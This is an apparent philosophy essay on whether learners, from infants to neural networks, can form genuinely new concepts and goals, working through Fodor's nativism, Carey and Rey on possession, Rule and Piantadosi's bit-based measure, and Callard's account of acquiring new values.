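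Language may prompt people to coin symbols. In an experiment by the psychologist Fei Xu, nine-month-olds saw a toy duck and a ball come out from behind a screen, one at a time. They distinguished the two if they heard a different word for each, but not if they heard the same word for both or two different tones. The words didn't describe the objects. Weiskopf thinks results like this suggest that hearing a word can prompt a child to form a concept, though the words may only have directed the babies' attention to a difference they could already represent.

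Coining a symbol could also help the learner that could think only about handing out coloured blocks and copying Ana. After watching her deal for a month, it could coin a symbol for how things end up when she deals. If it also developed a sustaining mechanism that responded to equal shares, it could aim at equal shares after Ana had gone home, and notice when she gave herself an extra block. It could not have formed that goal by combining its existing concepts of actions, colours and objects.

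### A goal about two lamps

A small network makes it possible to follow each step. Suppose that an agent faces two lamps and that the goal is to have exactly one of them lit. Let x₁ be 1 if the left lamp is lit and 0 if it isn't, and let x₂ do the same for the right lamp. A linear reward function multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The score is w₁ + b with only the left lamp lit and w₂ + b with only the right lamp lit, and these add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. With neither lamp lit the score is b, and with both lit it is w₁ + w₂ + b, which add up to the same total. If both one-lamp states scored higher than both of the others, the first total would be larger than the second. Since the totals are equal, no choice of weights represents the goal, and no amount of training could find one that does.

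We now add two hidden units. One switches on when x₁ + x₂ is more than 0.5, which means at least one lamp is lit. The other switches on when the sum is more than 1.5, which means both are lit.

| Lamps lit | At least one (h₁) | Both (h₂) | Reward h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reward is still linear, but in the new features, and it now states the goal.

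A programmer could put these features in by hand, but a network can also find its own. For this its hidden units have to switch on gradually, so that a slight change in a weight slightly changes the output. After each example, the standard method changes the weight from a lamp to a hidden unit by

Δw = η · e · v · s · x

Here η sets the size of the steps, e is the correct score minus the network's score, v is the weight from the hidden unit to the output, s is how steeply the hidden unit responds at that moment, and x is 1 if the lamp is lit. Suppose the network gives "left only" a score of 0.6 when the correct score is 1, so e is 0.4. If η is 0.1, v is 0.5 and s is 0.2, the weight from the left lamp goes up by 0.004.

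After thousands of such changes, the network will usually have hidden units that let it solve the task, though not always these two. No term in the formula stands for "at least one" or "both", and the network doesn't represent either idea as a candidate before it has a unit that responds that way.

If a trainer supplies the correct scores, the trainer already has the goal, and the network only acquires a way of representing it. But the scores could also come from a door that opens only when exactly one lamp is lit, in which case nobody needs to have thought of the goal beforehand.

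The example is weaker evidence of a genuinely new goal than it seems. A thinker who has a concept of each lamp being lit, along with AND, OR and NOT, can already express "exactly one is lit", which is one of the 16 concepts that can be built from two features. Training gave the agent a goal that a linear reward cannot express, but the goal is still one of those 16. Laurence and Margolis warn that networks have no special advantage against Fodor, because if each unit stands for some small feature, the network is just building complex concepts from simple ones.

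To get a case like Shea's, we have to replace the network's two meaningful inputs with a camera image of 10,000 pixels. No pixel means "lamp", since a lamp can appear anywhere in the picture. The network has to develop units that respond to lamps before it can develop one that responds when exactly one lamp is lit. It can't have built LAMP from concepts of the pixels, because it has none.

### Fodor's rejoinder

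A Fodorian has an answer even to the network with the camera. It extends what Fodor said about Papert's perceptron, and his later suggestion, which Shea reports, that our inborn endowment might determine the shape of the landscape in which concepts are the hollows. The answer goes like this:

1. The designers decide how many units the network has and how they connect. This fixes every possible setting of the weights, and each setting fixes what the network computes.
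2. So there is, in principle, a complete catalogue of what the network could ever represent, and it is complete before training starts.
3. Training only moves the network from one entry in the catalogue to another.
4. If the network moves because the data support the new entry, it is testing hypotheses that were available in advance. If not, the data merely cause the change, as a pill might, and the network hasn't learned anything.
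5. Either way, learning has not increased what the network can represent.

We can describe the catalogue exactly for the small network with the two lamps. The network has nine adjustable numbers: four weights from the lamps to the hidden units, two thresholds, two weights to the output and a constant. If a computer stores each number in 32 bits, there are at most 2^288 settings, or about 5 × 10^86. But there are only 16 ways to sort four states into successes and failures, so almost all of these settings give the same goal as some other setting. We could list all 16 possible goals before training began.

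The most important reply is that step 5 confuses what the network could come to represent with what it represents now. Laurence and Margolis mention the philosopher Jerry Samet's analogy of a camera, which neither learns its pictures nor has them built in. We can extend the analogy to a digital camera, which has a fixed number of pixels and so can record only a fixed range of images. Some of these would pass for photographs of your next birthday, but no such photograph is in the camera now.

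A stock of concepts is different. Someone who has RED and BLOCK but has never thought of a red block can already use both parts and needs only to combine them. The untrained network has no meaningful parts to combine. It cannot consider the goal of having exactly one lamp lit, even to reject it. The catalogue therefore lists what the network's goal space might become, not what the goal space is at the start. (How much this sort of potential should count towards possession is what Rule and Piantadosi try to measure.)

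Step 4 offers too few options. Fodor's argument requires the *learner* to represent the hypothesis. An engineer can describe each setting of the weights as a hypothesis about the data, but the network doesn't represent its own weights, let alone the claim that they are correct. Fodor might call the training rule a theory of confirmation, as he did with theories of habit. But his argument depends on the learner having to understand a hypothesis first, and the network doesn't have to.

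Training is also not much like taking a pill, because a pill would have its effect whatever the lamps were doing. If the door opened only when both lamps were lit, the same training procedure would give the same network a different feature.

Shea makes a similar point about how babies learn faces. Within half an hour of birth, infants prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. On a theory by John Morton and Mark Johnson, this inborn bias supplies faces to a second system, which gradually learns what distinguishes one face from another. Eventually the infant can recognise a particular man, John. If seeing John merely triggered the concept JOHN, it would be an accident that seeing John is what triggers it. Fodor's answer for doorknobs is that being a doorknob partly consists in how doorknobs affect minds like ours, but it is hard to believe the same about being John.

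One could also reject step 1, because brains grow. *The Neural Basis of Cognitive Development* (1997) argues that a child's surroundings influence the growth of the cortex and thereby build up what it can represent. If so, we can't deduce from a fixed design what a brain could learn. Japola-DesVergnes (2013) argues that Fodor's nativism could work only alongside a nativism about the brain itself, which she considers scientifically untenable. But a determined Fodorian would add the rules of growth to the catalogue, and everything that could grow from them. This makes the catalogue longer and much harder to write, but the reply about potential is still the one that matters.

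Weiskopf considers a related objection, based on the work of the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, that a mind's beliefs and purposes can't alter its basic architecture, which includes its stock of primitives. Weiskopf replies that the rules for combining symbols could be fixed even if the vocabulary isn't. A mind whose grammar has a place for nouns can add a noun without changing the grammar, but it couldn't add an adverb if the grammar had no place for adverbs.

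The rejoinder does show that training has limits. The agent with a linear reward and two inputs will never have the goal of lighting exactly one lamp, however long it trains, and every network of a fixed size has some limit of this kind.

### What trained networks have formed

Whether networks in fact form anything like concepts is an empirical question. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned some of Fodor's own criteria for concepts into tests. They used pictures in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. They examined five image networks, three of which had already trained on other pictures, and asked four questions:

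- Does the network's answer change in the right way when the relevant feature of the picture changes?
- Can one simple procedure detect a feature such as "horizontal" in every class that has it, including classes on which nobody fitted the procedure?
- Can one remove this feature from the network's internal code and leave the others intact?
- Does removing it change the network's answers as it should?

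The networks passed the first three tests but not the last. A network may not use a feature that researchers can read off from it. The method of removal was also crude, since it erased only what a linear procedure could find, and Lovering and Pavlick think better tools might change the result. They left out another of Fodor's criteria, that people learn many of their concepts, because they saw little controversy over whether modern networks learn concepts, though Fodor would have disputed that they do.

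Lovering and Pavlick looked for features they had chosen themselves. Work on AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, goes further. AlphaZero started with the rules and the positions of the pieces and learned by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts nobody had given it, such as a threat of checkmate, became easier to read from its internal activity as training went on.

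Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, then searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack. They looked for directions in its internal activity that helped explain its moves, and kept those they could teach to another network and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four did better on new positions of the same kind. This is fairly good evidence that the directions are more than statistical artifacts, though the experiment was small and the grandmasters may have picked up something other than the concept itself.

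One could in principle define any of these concepts by listing the positions it applies to, but the untrained network had no concepts from which to compile such a list. AlphaZero's ultimate goal, however, never changed. Its makers rewarded it for winning, and it could treat new kinds of position as worth reaching only as a means to that end.

More recent systems have produced novelty that experts find striking. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, along with a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely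 new construction.

This construction is certainly newly formed, and nobody had reached it before. The Lean version shows that it could be expressed in an existing language, but doesn't show whether the AI had to form new primitives to find it. The goal was not new, since people such as Moshkovitz already had it.

### Goals that determine what an agent distinguishes

In all these examples, somebody or something sets the goal, and the learner develops the representations it needs. The usual theory of reinforcement learning goes further and assumes that an agent first has a description of the possible states of the world, and that a reward function then assigns values to those states. If this is right, an agent's goal space can contain only goals that the agent can distinguish using that description.

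Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that states and values arise together from the agent's goal. They were inspired by the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. Someone who wants a drink may count various objects as cups, even if they have nothing in common except that one can drink from them.

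Formally, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. If the agent ranks two distributions equally, they belong to the same "telic state". For example, a person who only wants to walk to the park can treat all the routes there as equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't. A pedestrian who wants to cross the road needs to notice the signal, and one who wants a taxi needs to notice which taxis are free.

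The lamps fit this scheme. For an agent that wants exactly one lamp lit, "left only" and "right only" are the same state, and so are "neither" and "both". An agent that wants as much light as possible would group them differently, because it has to distinguish "both" from "neither". In each case, the grouping doesn't have to exist before the agent has its goal.

However, the walker could not divide the routes by whether they pass the café unless her experience of the routes already differed in some way. In Amir and colleagues' framework, a goal ranks distributions over sequences of actions and observations, so what the agent can do and observe limits its possible goals. An agent that could not detect the lamps could not prefer having one of them lit. The Fodorian can therefore still find a space that comes before the goals, but it is a space of possible experiences rather than concepts. The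 agent need not be able to think about any of the groupings that its goals may later impose on that space.

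## Whether being able to form a concept or goal means already having it

A Fodorian can say that an untrained network in some sense already has everything it could come to represent. Georges Rey takes a similar view of people.

### Possessed and manifest concepts

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey explains Rey's distinction between possessing a concept and the concept being manifest. A concept is manifest if a thinker can use it now to reason, learn or act, and she possesses it if it could become manifest. On this view, a two-year-old who recites "seven" without understanding it already possesses SEVEN, and learning to count only makes the concept manifest.

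Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, concludes that concepts are both innate and often learned. He grants that learning can increase a child's "functioning psychological expressive power", roughly what she can think with, but denies that it increases her "semantic expressive power", the range of things her primitives and logic allow. In *Innateness*, Rey and Steven Gross compare learning a concept with becoming immune to a disease. The immunologist Niels Jerne argued that the body has the right antibodies before an infection activates them. Similarly, a small child might be unable to think about fractions only because she lacks the memory or the motivation to use concepts she was born with.

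Rey relies partly on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. If the date is in the year 3000, every emerald that anyone has examined so far is grue as well as green. We can invent as many such words as we like by changing the date. A child who sees green things and forms the concept GREEN has settled on one of endlessly many concepts that fit what she has seen. Rey thinks she can do this only by selecting from hypotheses she can already express.

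Carey calls possession in Rey's sense "unproblematic, but empty", because people must have had the potential to think whatever they end up thinking. Even someone who believes that newborns have no concepts would have to agree that future physicists possess QUARK at birth in this sense. Carey wants to know what a child can think with now, and what kinds of learning will change this.

She answers the puzzle about grue by arguing that a learning process can favour one outcome without representing the alternatives. Her main example is the indigo bunting, a songbird that navigates by the stars when it migrates. The stars that lie to the north change over thousands of years, so the birds are unlikely to inherit a star map. Instead, nestlings watch the sky turn and memorise the stars around its centre of rotation. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different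 point, the birds later treated that point as north.

A young bunting could learn any of a huge number of star patterns, but nothing in its brain describes them all, and it doesn't compare them. Carey thinks people form concepts of animals in a similar way. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time forms the concept KANGAROO without having to consider and reject KANGADILE, a concept that would apply to kangaroos until 2040 and to crocodiles after that.

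Rule and Piantadosi point out that the bunting may already represent north and only learn where to find it, so the bird may not be acquiring a new concept. But Carey's answer to Rey doesn't depend on whether the bird acquires one. Goodman's puzzle shows that learners must have biases, and a learner can be biased towards green without being able to think about grue.

Carey's example of a parrot called Alex is closer to human concept learning. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg had taught him to say how many objects there were, from "one" to "six". He learned "three" and "four" first, and nobody taught him to count. Pepperberg later taught him names for the written numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. What he learned about their order would also have been true if 7 meant twenty and 8 meant twenty-one. Yet the first time someone showed him seven objects and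 asked how many there were, he used his word for seven.

Rey could say that Alex selected SEVEN from the concepts he already had. Carey says that Alex extended a pattern, because the numbers he already knew were one apart. They can agree that something about Alex made him settle on seven and still disagree about whether he had the concept SEVEN before then.

### The dispute without the words "innate" and "possess"

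The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is only about words. We ban the disputed words and see whether the two sides still disagree. Rule and Piantadosi think Rey's version of nativism fails this test, because it depends entirely on what "innate" and "possession" mean.

We can apply the test to the two-year-old who is about to learn to count. Everyone agrees that she isn't yet using a symbol that means seven, and that she probably will in a few years. If this is all Rey means when he says she possesses SEVEN, he and Carey don't disagree about the child.

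But three questions remain that use neither of the banned words:

- Does her brain already contain a symbol for seven that she has never used?
- Could she express seven by combining symbols that she can already use?
- Will she learn to count by testing a hypothesis about seven, or in some other way?

Rey and Gross distinguish concepts that are "lying in wait" from those that a thinker could only construct. Carey thinks the child has no unused symbol lying in wait, and that much of the child's learning isn't hypothesis testing. She is less certain about what the child could construct. If infants' logic turned out to be rich enough to define the numbers, she says, she would back away from her claim that learning to count adds expressive power. She doubts it is that rich, partly because mathematicians found such definitions only after two thousand years of work on formal logic.

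So the dispute is partly about words, but less than Rule and Piantadosi suggest. Even if Rey and Carey both stopped talking about possessing concepts, researchers could discover facts that would count against one or the other.

Goals raise the same problem, because a goal space consists of the goals that an agent *could* represent and select. In thirty years, a newborn baby may have the goal of paying off a mortgage. Her ten-year-old sister, who knows about houses and borrowing, could understand that goal after a two-minute explanation. Their father already understands it, but he rents and has no mortgage to pay off. If being able to form a goal eventually is enough to have it in one's goal space, then this goal is in all three people's goal spaces, and we haven't described how they differ.

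### Minds with nothing left to express

Rule and Piantadosi doubt that people could gain expressive power even in principle, because they think human minds already have all the expressive power possible. A system is Turing-universal if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, and such a system can be simple. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white squares. Eight rules determine each square's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. For instance, a black square between two black squares turns white. With the right starting row and enough space and time, Rule 110 can compute anything that a laptop can.

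If the mind is a computation, concepts are presumably computations too. A Turing-universal mind with unlimited time and memory could then express every possible concept. Rule and Piantadosi give two main reasons to think that human minds are Turing-universal. The first is that Alan Turing designed his imaginary machine in 1936 as a model of a person calculating with pencil and paper. The second is that people can learn universal systems, including programming languages, and reason about how they behave.

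The learner that had only SMALL and RED was much weaker than this, so it could never express TALLER THAN. The learner with sixty goals was also weak. If we gave it a programming language and let it detect who was holding which blocks, it could write a test that counted each child's blocks and compared the totals. Equal shares would then lie within its compositional closure, even though nobody had given it EQUAL as a primitive.

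If people are Turing-universal, Fodor was right in 1975 that learning cannot add to what they can express in principle. But we can infer very little from his conclusion about what they start with, because it would be equally true of a mind that began with half a million concepts and one that began with two meaningless symbols.

The symbols could be meaningless because a universal system's primitives don't have to be concepts. A computer stores each letter of a text as a string of bits, none of which is a letter. Rule and Piantadosi think a mind may similarly build its concepts from much simpler operations. If so, a baby has the operations needed to build ELECTRON, but she can't use them to wonder about electrons. As with the untrained network, this makes it harder to say that she already has the concept.

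Being able to run every program also may not be enough to think about everything. The same program could track fish in one computer and share prices in another, depending on where its data came from. Rule and Piantadosi leave open what gives a concept its content. If content depends partly on connections to the world, as Fodor believed, a mind that can run every program may still need to acquire some of those connections.

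Turing discussed a version of the problem in 1950. A machine's rules have to specify how it will respond to anything that might happen to it, so it seems paradoxical that the machine could learn. Turing answered that the rules that change as the machine learns are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". A laptop's processor, for example, always follows the same basic rules, even as its owner installs, edits and deletes programs.

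### Six parts in a five-part memory

Real minds have limited memory, and Rule and Piantadosi argue that learning can extend what such minds can express. Someone who can combine at most five symbols at a time can't express a concept that takes six. But if she gives one name to three of the symbols and a second name to the other three, she can express the concept by joining the two names. Psychologists call this chunking.

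The same thing can happen with a goal. Suppose a boy starting work in a restaurant can keep only five conditions in mind at once. The manager wants every table to have the fork on the left, the knife on the right, the glass above the knife, the napkin folded, the candle lit and the chairs pushed in. The boy keeps forgetting one of them. After a week he thinks of the fork, knife and glass conditions together as LAID, and of the other three as FINISHED. He can now aim for a table that is LAID and FINISHED, which gives him only two conditions to keep in mind.

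Chunks can also contain other chunks. Without chunks, the boy can aim at five conditions. If each of his five symbols stands for a group of five conditions, he can aim at 25, and if each stands for five such groups, he can aim at 125.

Rey and Gross would call these names abbreviations, which give the boy new ways to represent things he could always have expressed. Fodor knew that learning a language might help people in this way, but he thought it didn't matter to his argument, which was about what a mind could express with unlimited resources. Rule and Piantadosi think this was a mistake, because no one's mind has unlimited resources.

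Both sides can agree that the six-part goal is newly reachable for the boy. Whether we also call it newly expressible depends on whether we count his memory as part of his system of representation. For predicting what he will do on his first evening, the limit on his memory matters more than what he could do without that limit.

The boy could also write the six conditions on a card and check them one at a time. He would then be pursuing the whole goal without having all of it in mind at once. Turing's human calculator relied on paper in much the same way, so it is hard to say exactly where a person's goal space ends.

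### Measuring how much of a concept someone has

Rule and Piantadosi propose that possessing a concept is a matter of degree, and they measure it in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, two bits between four, and log₂ N bits between N. Their formula is:

Degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c, whoever the learner is. It can be defined as the length of the shortest computer program that produces c. R(c) is the information a particular learner still needs from outside to represent c.

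They illustrate this with four imaginary word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*. The book has about 489,000 characters. English is fairly predictable, so each character carries a little over one bit, and the whole text contains about 587,000 bits. All four programs have an ordinary keyboard, but three also have special buttons. One program has a single button that displays the whole book. Another has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, which the user must press in the right order. There are 19! possible orders, so specifying the right one takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. The last program has a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences.

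Rule and Piantadosi say it takes 36,316 bits to put the sentences in order, which would mean the program possesses 94% of the text. But 36,316 is the natural logarithm of 4,850!, and dividing by ln 2 to convert it to bits gives about 52,400, so the correct percentage is 91%.

| Program | Bits the user must supply | Share of the text possessed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | close to 0% |
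| One button per sentence | about 52,400 | 91% |
| One button per chapter | about 57 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the book | very few | almost 100% |

Each of these programs can display any text that someone types in, so in the sense that Carey attributes to Rey, they all possess *The Hobbit* and every unwritten book. The formula captures an obvious difference between the programs that this sense of possession leaves out.

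It also allows for concepts that are harder to learn than they should be. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people's ordinary ideas about space and time make relativity harder to learn. R would then be larger than T, so the degree of possession would be negative, which they call anti-possession.

Some goals may be like this too. A trainee counsellor can read in one sentence that she should listen to her clients without trying to solve their problems. But she is so used to helping people by solving their problems that she keeps taking this as advice on finding better solutions. Her supervisor may need months to explain the goal to her.

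On this measure, a learner can acquire a concept even through what Fodor called belief fixation. The learner working out what "dax" means first gave SMALL OR RED a probability of 0.2, and so needed log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits, of information to select it. After two examples the probability was 1, so the learner needed no more information. The learner's degree of possession therefore rose by about 2.3 bits, whatever T is.

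### Problems with the measure

In the dax case, the second example reduced the probability of RED to 0, so the information needed to select it became infinite. Applied mechanically, the formula wrongly implies that the learner has lost the concept RED, when she still understands it and knows that it is the wrong answer. The formula also gives the same score for STRIPED to the merely dogmatic learner and to the one who couldn't think about stripes at all.

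Rule and Piantadosi could reply that possession depends on the context. The learner would select RED easily if someone asked her about fire engines. This is reasonable, but then we can't tell from a single score whether the learner lacks a concept or just has no use for it at the moment. We would have to look at how easily she selects it in many situations.

Another problem is that T depends on the language in which we write the shortest program. For any two universal programming languages A and B, there is a constant k such that

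|T_A(c) − T_B(c)| ≤ k

for every c. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. Rule and Piantadosi cite this result as a reason to treat T as relatively objective. If k is 2,000 bits, it hardly matters for the text of *The Hobbit*, but it could matter a great deal for a concept that takes 20 bits to specify. A language that had GRUE as a basic term, along with its opposite BLEEN, could make GREEN the more complicated concept.

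The formula takes a revealing form if we measure both quantities with probabilities. Let P(c) be the probability that the learner selects c, and let Q(c) be the probability that some neutral reference system does. Then T(c) = −log₂ Q(c) and R(c) = −log₂ P(c), so

T(c) − R(c) = log₂ [P(c) / Q(c)]

A score of 10 bits therefore means that the learner is 1,024 (2^10) times as likely to select c as the reference system is. If we used the learner's own mind as the reference, every concept would score zero, so we have to choose a different system to compare the learner with.

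Simple concepts also get low scores even if someone has mastered them. If RED takes 10 bits to specify, a painter can't score more than 10 for it. If CARBURETTOR takes 2,000 bits, a trainee mechanic who half understands it scores 1,000. Rule and Piantadosi welcome such differences, since a haiku contains much less information than a novel. But we would ordinarily say that the painter grasps her concept much better than the mechanic grasps his.

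We could use percentages instead, as Rule and Piantadosi do for the word processors. The mechanic would then score 50%. But selecting even a familiar concept takes some information. If the painter knows 16 colours and is equally likely to think of each, selecting RED takes 4 bits, so she would possess only 60% of it. Her score for RED would drop slightly each time she learned another colour.

The measure is still useful. It works best for comparing the same learner before and after learning, because T then cancels out, leaving only the change in R.

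### Who supplies the information in a new goal

We can use this to work out how much chunking helped the boy in the restaurant. Suppose he started with symbols for 64 conditions and was equally likely to think of each. Selecting one symbol takes 6 bits, so selecting the six he needed, one after another, takes 36. Once he also has LAID and FINISHED, there are 66 symbols, but he needs only two of them, and selecting two takes about 12 bits. His possession of the goal has therefore risen by about 24 bits. Other six-part goals have become slightly harder to select, because he has two more symbols to choose from.

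The manager gave the boy this goal, so the boy didn't invent it. But the formula makes it hard to see how he could have. It divides the T bits that specify a goal into R bits that come from outside and T − R bits that the agent supplies. The agent already had the bits it supplied and didn't invent the bits that came from outside, so no part of the goal seems to be both new and the agent's own.

Rule and Piantadosi don't discuss this dilemma, but they insist on the arithmetic behind it. Someone who picks four avocados and now has ten must have started with six. They also cite a result in information theory that implies, roughly, that a computation can rearrange or lose information but not create it.

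Yet they also say that J. R. R. Tolkien had to create about 587,000 bits to write *The Hobbit*. If that is right, there must be some way to create information. Tolkien took some of it from elsewhere, including most of his dwarves' names, which come from an Old Norse poem. But it would be strange to conclude that he copied the rest or had it in his head all along.

Part of the answer is that invention takes work, which T doesn't measure. A short program can print the first billion digits of π, so those digits contain very little information in this sense, but they can still surprise the program's author. Likewise, the rules of chess determine which positions are winning, but players took centuries to learn that some kinds of position are worth aiming for. A player who discovers another such kind adds no information to the rules, yet she has found a goal that no one could have stated beforehand.

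Chance offers another answer to Fodor's puzzle. Rule and Piantadosi use "environment" to mean any source of information outside the mechanism that selects a concept, including the learner's own memory and imagination. Some of the R bits can therefore come from inside the agent. If one of these sources is random, as in Deigan's example of a child who samples theories, its bits weren't in the agent before and didn't come from the outside world.

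The boy could toss a coin 36 times and use the results to select six of his original 64 symbols. This would give him one of about 69 billion combinations, probably one that nobody had ever thought of. The goal would be new, but he would hardly have invented it, since he would have ended up with the same goal if he had found the same 36 results on a piece of paper. Producing the results by a random process inside his head doesn't seem to make him any more of an inventor.

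It makes more of a difference if he rejects most of what chance produces. Suppose he wants to arrange a table in a new way that will please the customers, and only one combination in 1,024 meets his standards. He keeps tossing the coin until he gets a combination that does. His standards then supply 10 of the 36 bits, since log₂ 1,024 = 10, and chance supplies the other 26. The goal is new because of the bits that came from chance, but it is still his because he used his own standards to select it.

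The immune system, which Rey and Gross compared with concept learning, works similarly. Cells make antibodies by shuffling a limited number of gene segments at random, and the cells whose antibodies recognise an infection multiply. The antibody that defeats a new virus may well exist before the virus arrives, but no gene specifies it in advance.

Inventing a goal plausibly means producing candidates that one didn't already have and keeping those that one has some reason to prefer, since nobody, not even Tolkien, could supply bits that were both new to them and already their own. Agents can invent goals in this way even if their primitives never change. But the boy already wanted to please the customers before he tossed the coin. If he is to start caring about something that none of his present standards favour, he can't use those standards to choose it.

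## Whether a learner can have reasons to adopt a value it lacks

Even if the boy in the restaurant had been born able to represent every possible goal, his present standards couldn't lead him to care about something that none of them support.

Valuing something takes more than believing it is good. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, adopts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, on which someone who values opera believes that it is good, has feelings about it, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and regards these responses as justified. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but it doesn't matter much to her. Her mother's reason for making an expensive trip to the Bayreuth festival would be obvious, because she values opera, but Callard's friends would be mystified if Callard made the same trip. This raises the question of what reason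 someone in Callard's position could have for coming to value opera as her mother does.

### Strawson's dilemma

The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do:

1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally.
2. To be truly responsible for what they do, they would have to be truly responsible for how they are, at least in some respects.
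3. For that, they would have to have chosen to be that way.
4. But nobody can make a reasoned choice without principles of choice, such as values and preferences, and people would have to have chosen these too.
5. That choice would require still earlier principles, and so on without end.

Chance doesn't help. If a random event in someone's brain makes her a better person, Strawson says, she is merely lucky.

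Galen Strawson argues against responsibility so complete that it would at least make sense to punish someone for ever in hell. He doesn't deny that people can change themselves. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts his argument into a dilemma about values. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, she has only worked out what she was already committed to, and has created nothing. If it doesn't follow from them, it came by accident or from outside, so she didn't bring about the change herself.

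Suppose a woman who values her health comes to value running because it will keep her healthy. She has found a means to an end she already had. If she used to hate running, this discovery doesn't fully explain the change, since she could have given up on her health instead. Perhaps her old values determined her choice, because health mattered more to her than avoiding running. If nothing determined it, her choice was arbitrary.

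The regress matters less here than it does for ultimate responsibility. Everyone gets their first values from heredity and upbringing, without choosing them, but that leaves open whether a person can later have a reason to acquire a value that those first ones don't support.

### A pill for loving opera

Callard doesn't compare this dilemma with Fodor's argument, but the two have much the same form. For Fodor, a new concept is either a combination of old ones or acquired without learning, as if from a pill. The philosopher Robert Noggle, whom Callard quotes, similarly distinguishes changes in values that grow out of a person's existing attitudes from those that result from "sudden organic trauma" or "nefarious brain surgery".

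The parallel is only partial, because combining concepts is much easier than deriving values. Anyone can think of collecting as many left shoes as possible, but most people have no values that would give them a reason to do it. If a man came to care about left shoes for their own sake, his new value wouldn't follow from his old ones.

Fodor's objection to the pill also differs from the one in Callard's dilemma. For Fodor, taking a pill isn't learning because the pill provides no evidence. In Callard's dilemma, the problem is that a change from outside isn't the person's own doing. A toddler who touches a hot stove learns from evidence without having set out to learn anything. Conversely, a woman might deliberately take a pill that makes people love opera so that she can enjoy evenings out with her husband. The change is her own doing, but she hasn't found out anything about opera.

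Listening to operas might also cause her to love them. But then her response would depend on what she heard, and bad singing would probably have a different effect.

### Judging new values by old ones

Philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard describe how people reflect on their impulses and approve or reject them. An addict, for example, may want a drug and wish he didn't. Callard agrees that people do this but denies that it can give them new values.

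Callard imagines someone with exactly three values. Suppose this person values her career, her family and honesty. If she asks whether her career is worth valuing, she is biased, because she already values it. She could set that value aside and ask whether someone who valued only family and honesty should also value a career. But she isn't that person, so according to Callard, the answer doesn't tell her what she should value.

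This seems too strong, since finding that her family and her honesty both count against her career would surely give her something to think about. Callard allows for this by letting her ask how well all three values fit together. The woman may then conclude that she ought to care less about her career, or care about something new, such as political activism. But she may still not care about activism, since people can be convinced that they ought to feel something without feeling it.

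The worry about bias doesn't arise for a value the woman lacks, because she can ask whether her three values support political activism without first setting activism aside. But if they do, she is only working out what her old values require.

She could act on her conclusion and try to make herself care. Callard calls this self-cultivation and gives an example from her own life. As a vegetarian visiting relatives in Hungary, she kept having to refuse the food they had cooked. She valued being a good guest and thought a good guest should enjoy the meal, so she set out to like meat, not just to eat it. But the change served a value she already had, and she knew from the start what she would gain from it.

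The philosopher Jean Hampton tells the story of a banker who left Wall Street for clown school. Callard points out that the banker had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, so he had very little to learn about what he valued.

The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks that taking up a goal can create reasons, much as making a promise does. A father who rashly promises his son fireworks may then have a duty to provide them. Callard asks why the father made the promise. If his values explain it, he had them before he promised, and if nothing explains it, the promise was arbitrary.

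### Learning to love classical music

Callard's main example of what she calls aspiration is learning to appreciate classical music. Bill has never liked it, but he takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to relax him or impress anyone, and it takes time and money away from things he already cares about. He could say he is doing it for the intrinsic value of music, but this would sound hollow, because he doesn't yet appreciate that value.

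In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) gives the names Brad and Jane to two students in another of Callard's examples. Brad takes a music class only for the grade. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse an easy way to get one if it taught her nothing about music. She has to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony, which a music lover wouldn't need to do.

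If Jane says she is listening because music is valuable, she claims to love it more than she does. If she says she is listening for the grade, she sounds like Brad. Callard answers that Jane has a single "proleptic" reason with two faces. One face appeals to Jane as she is now, and might be the grade or the chocolate. The other is the value of music as Jane will appreciate it if she succeeds.

Callard uses this idea to escape the dilemma. She calls the person who starts the process S1 and the person with the new value S2, and she accepts two requirements:

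- **Continuity:** the standards that apply to one of them must depend on the standards that apply to the other.
- **Novelty:** S2 must have at least one value that doesn't depend on the values of S1.

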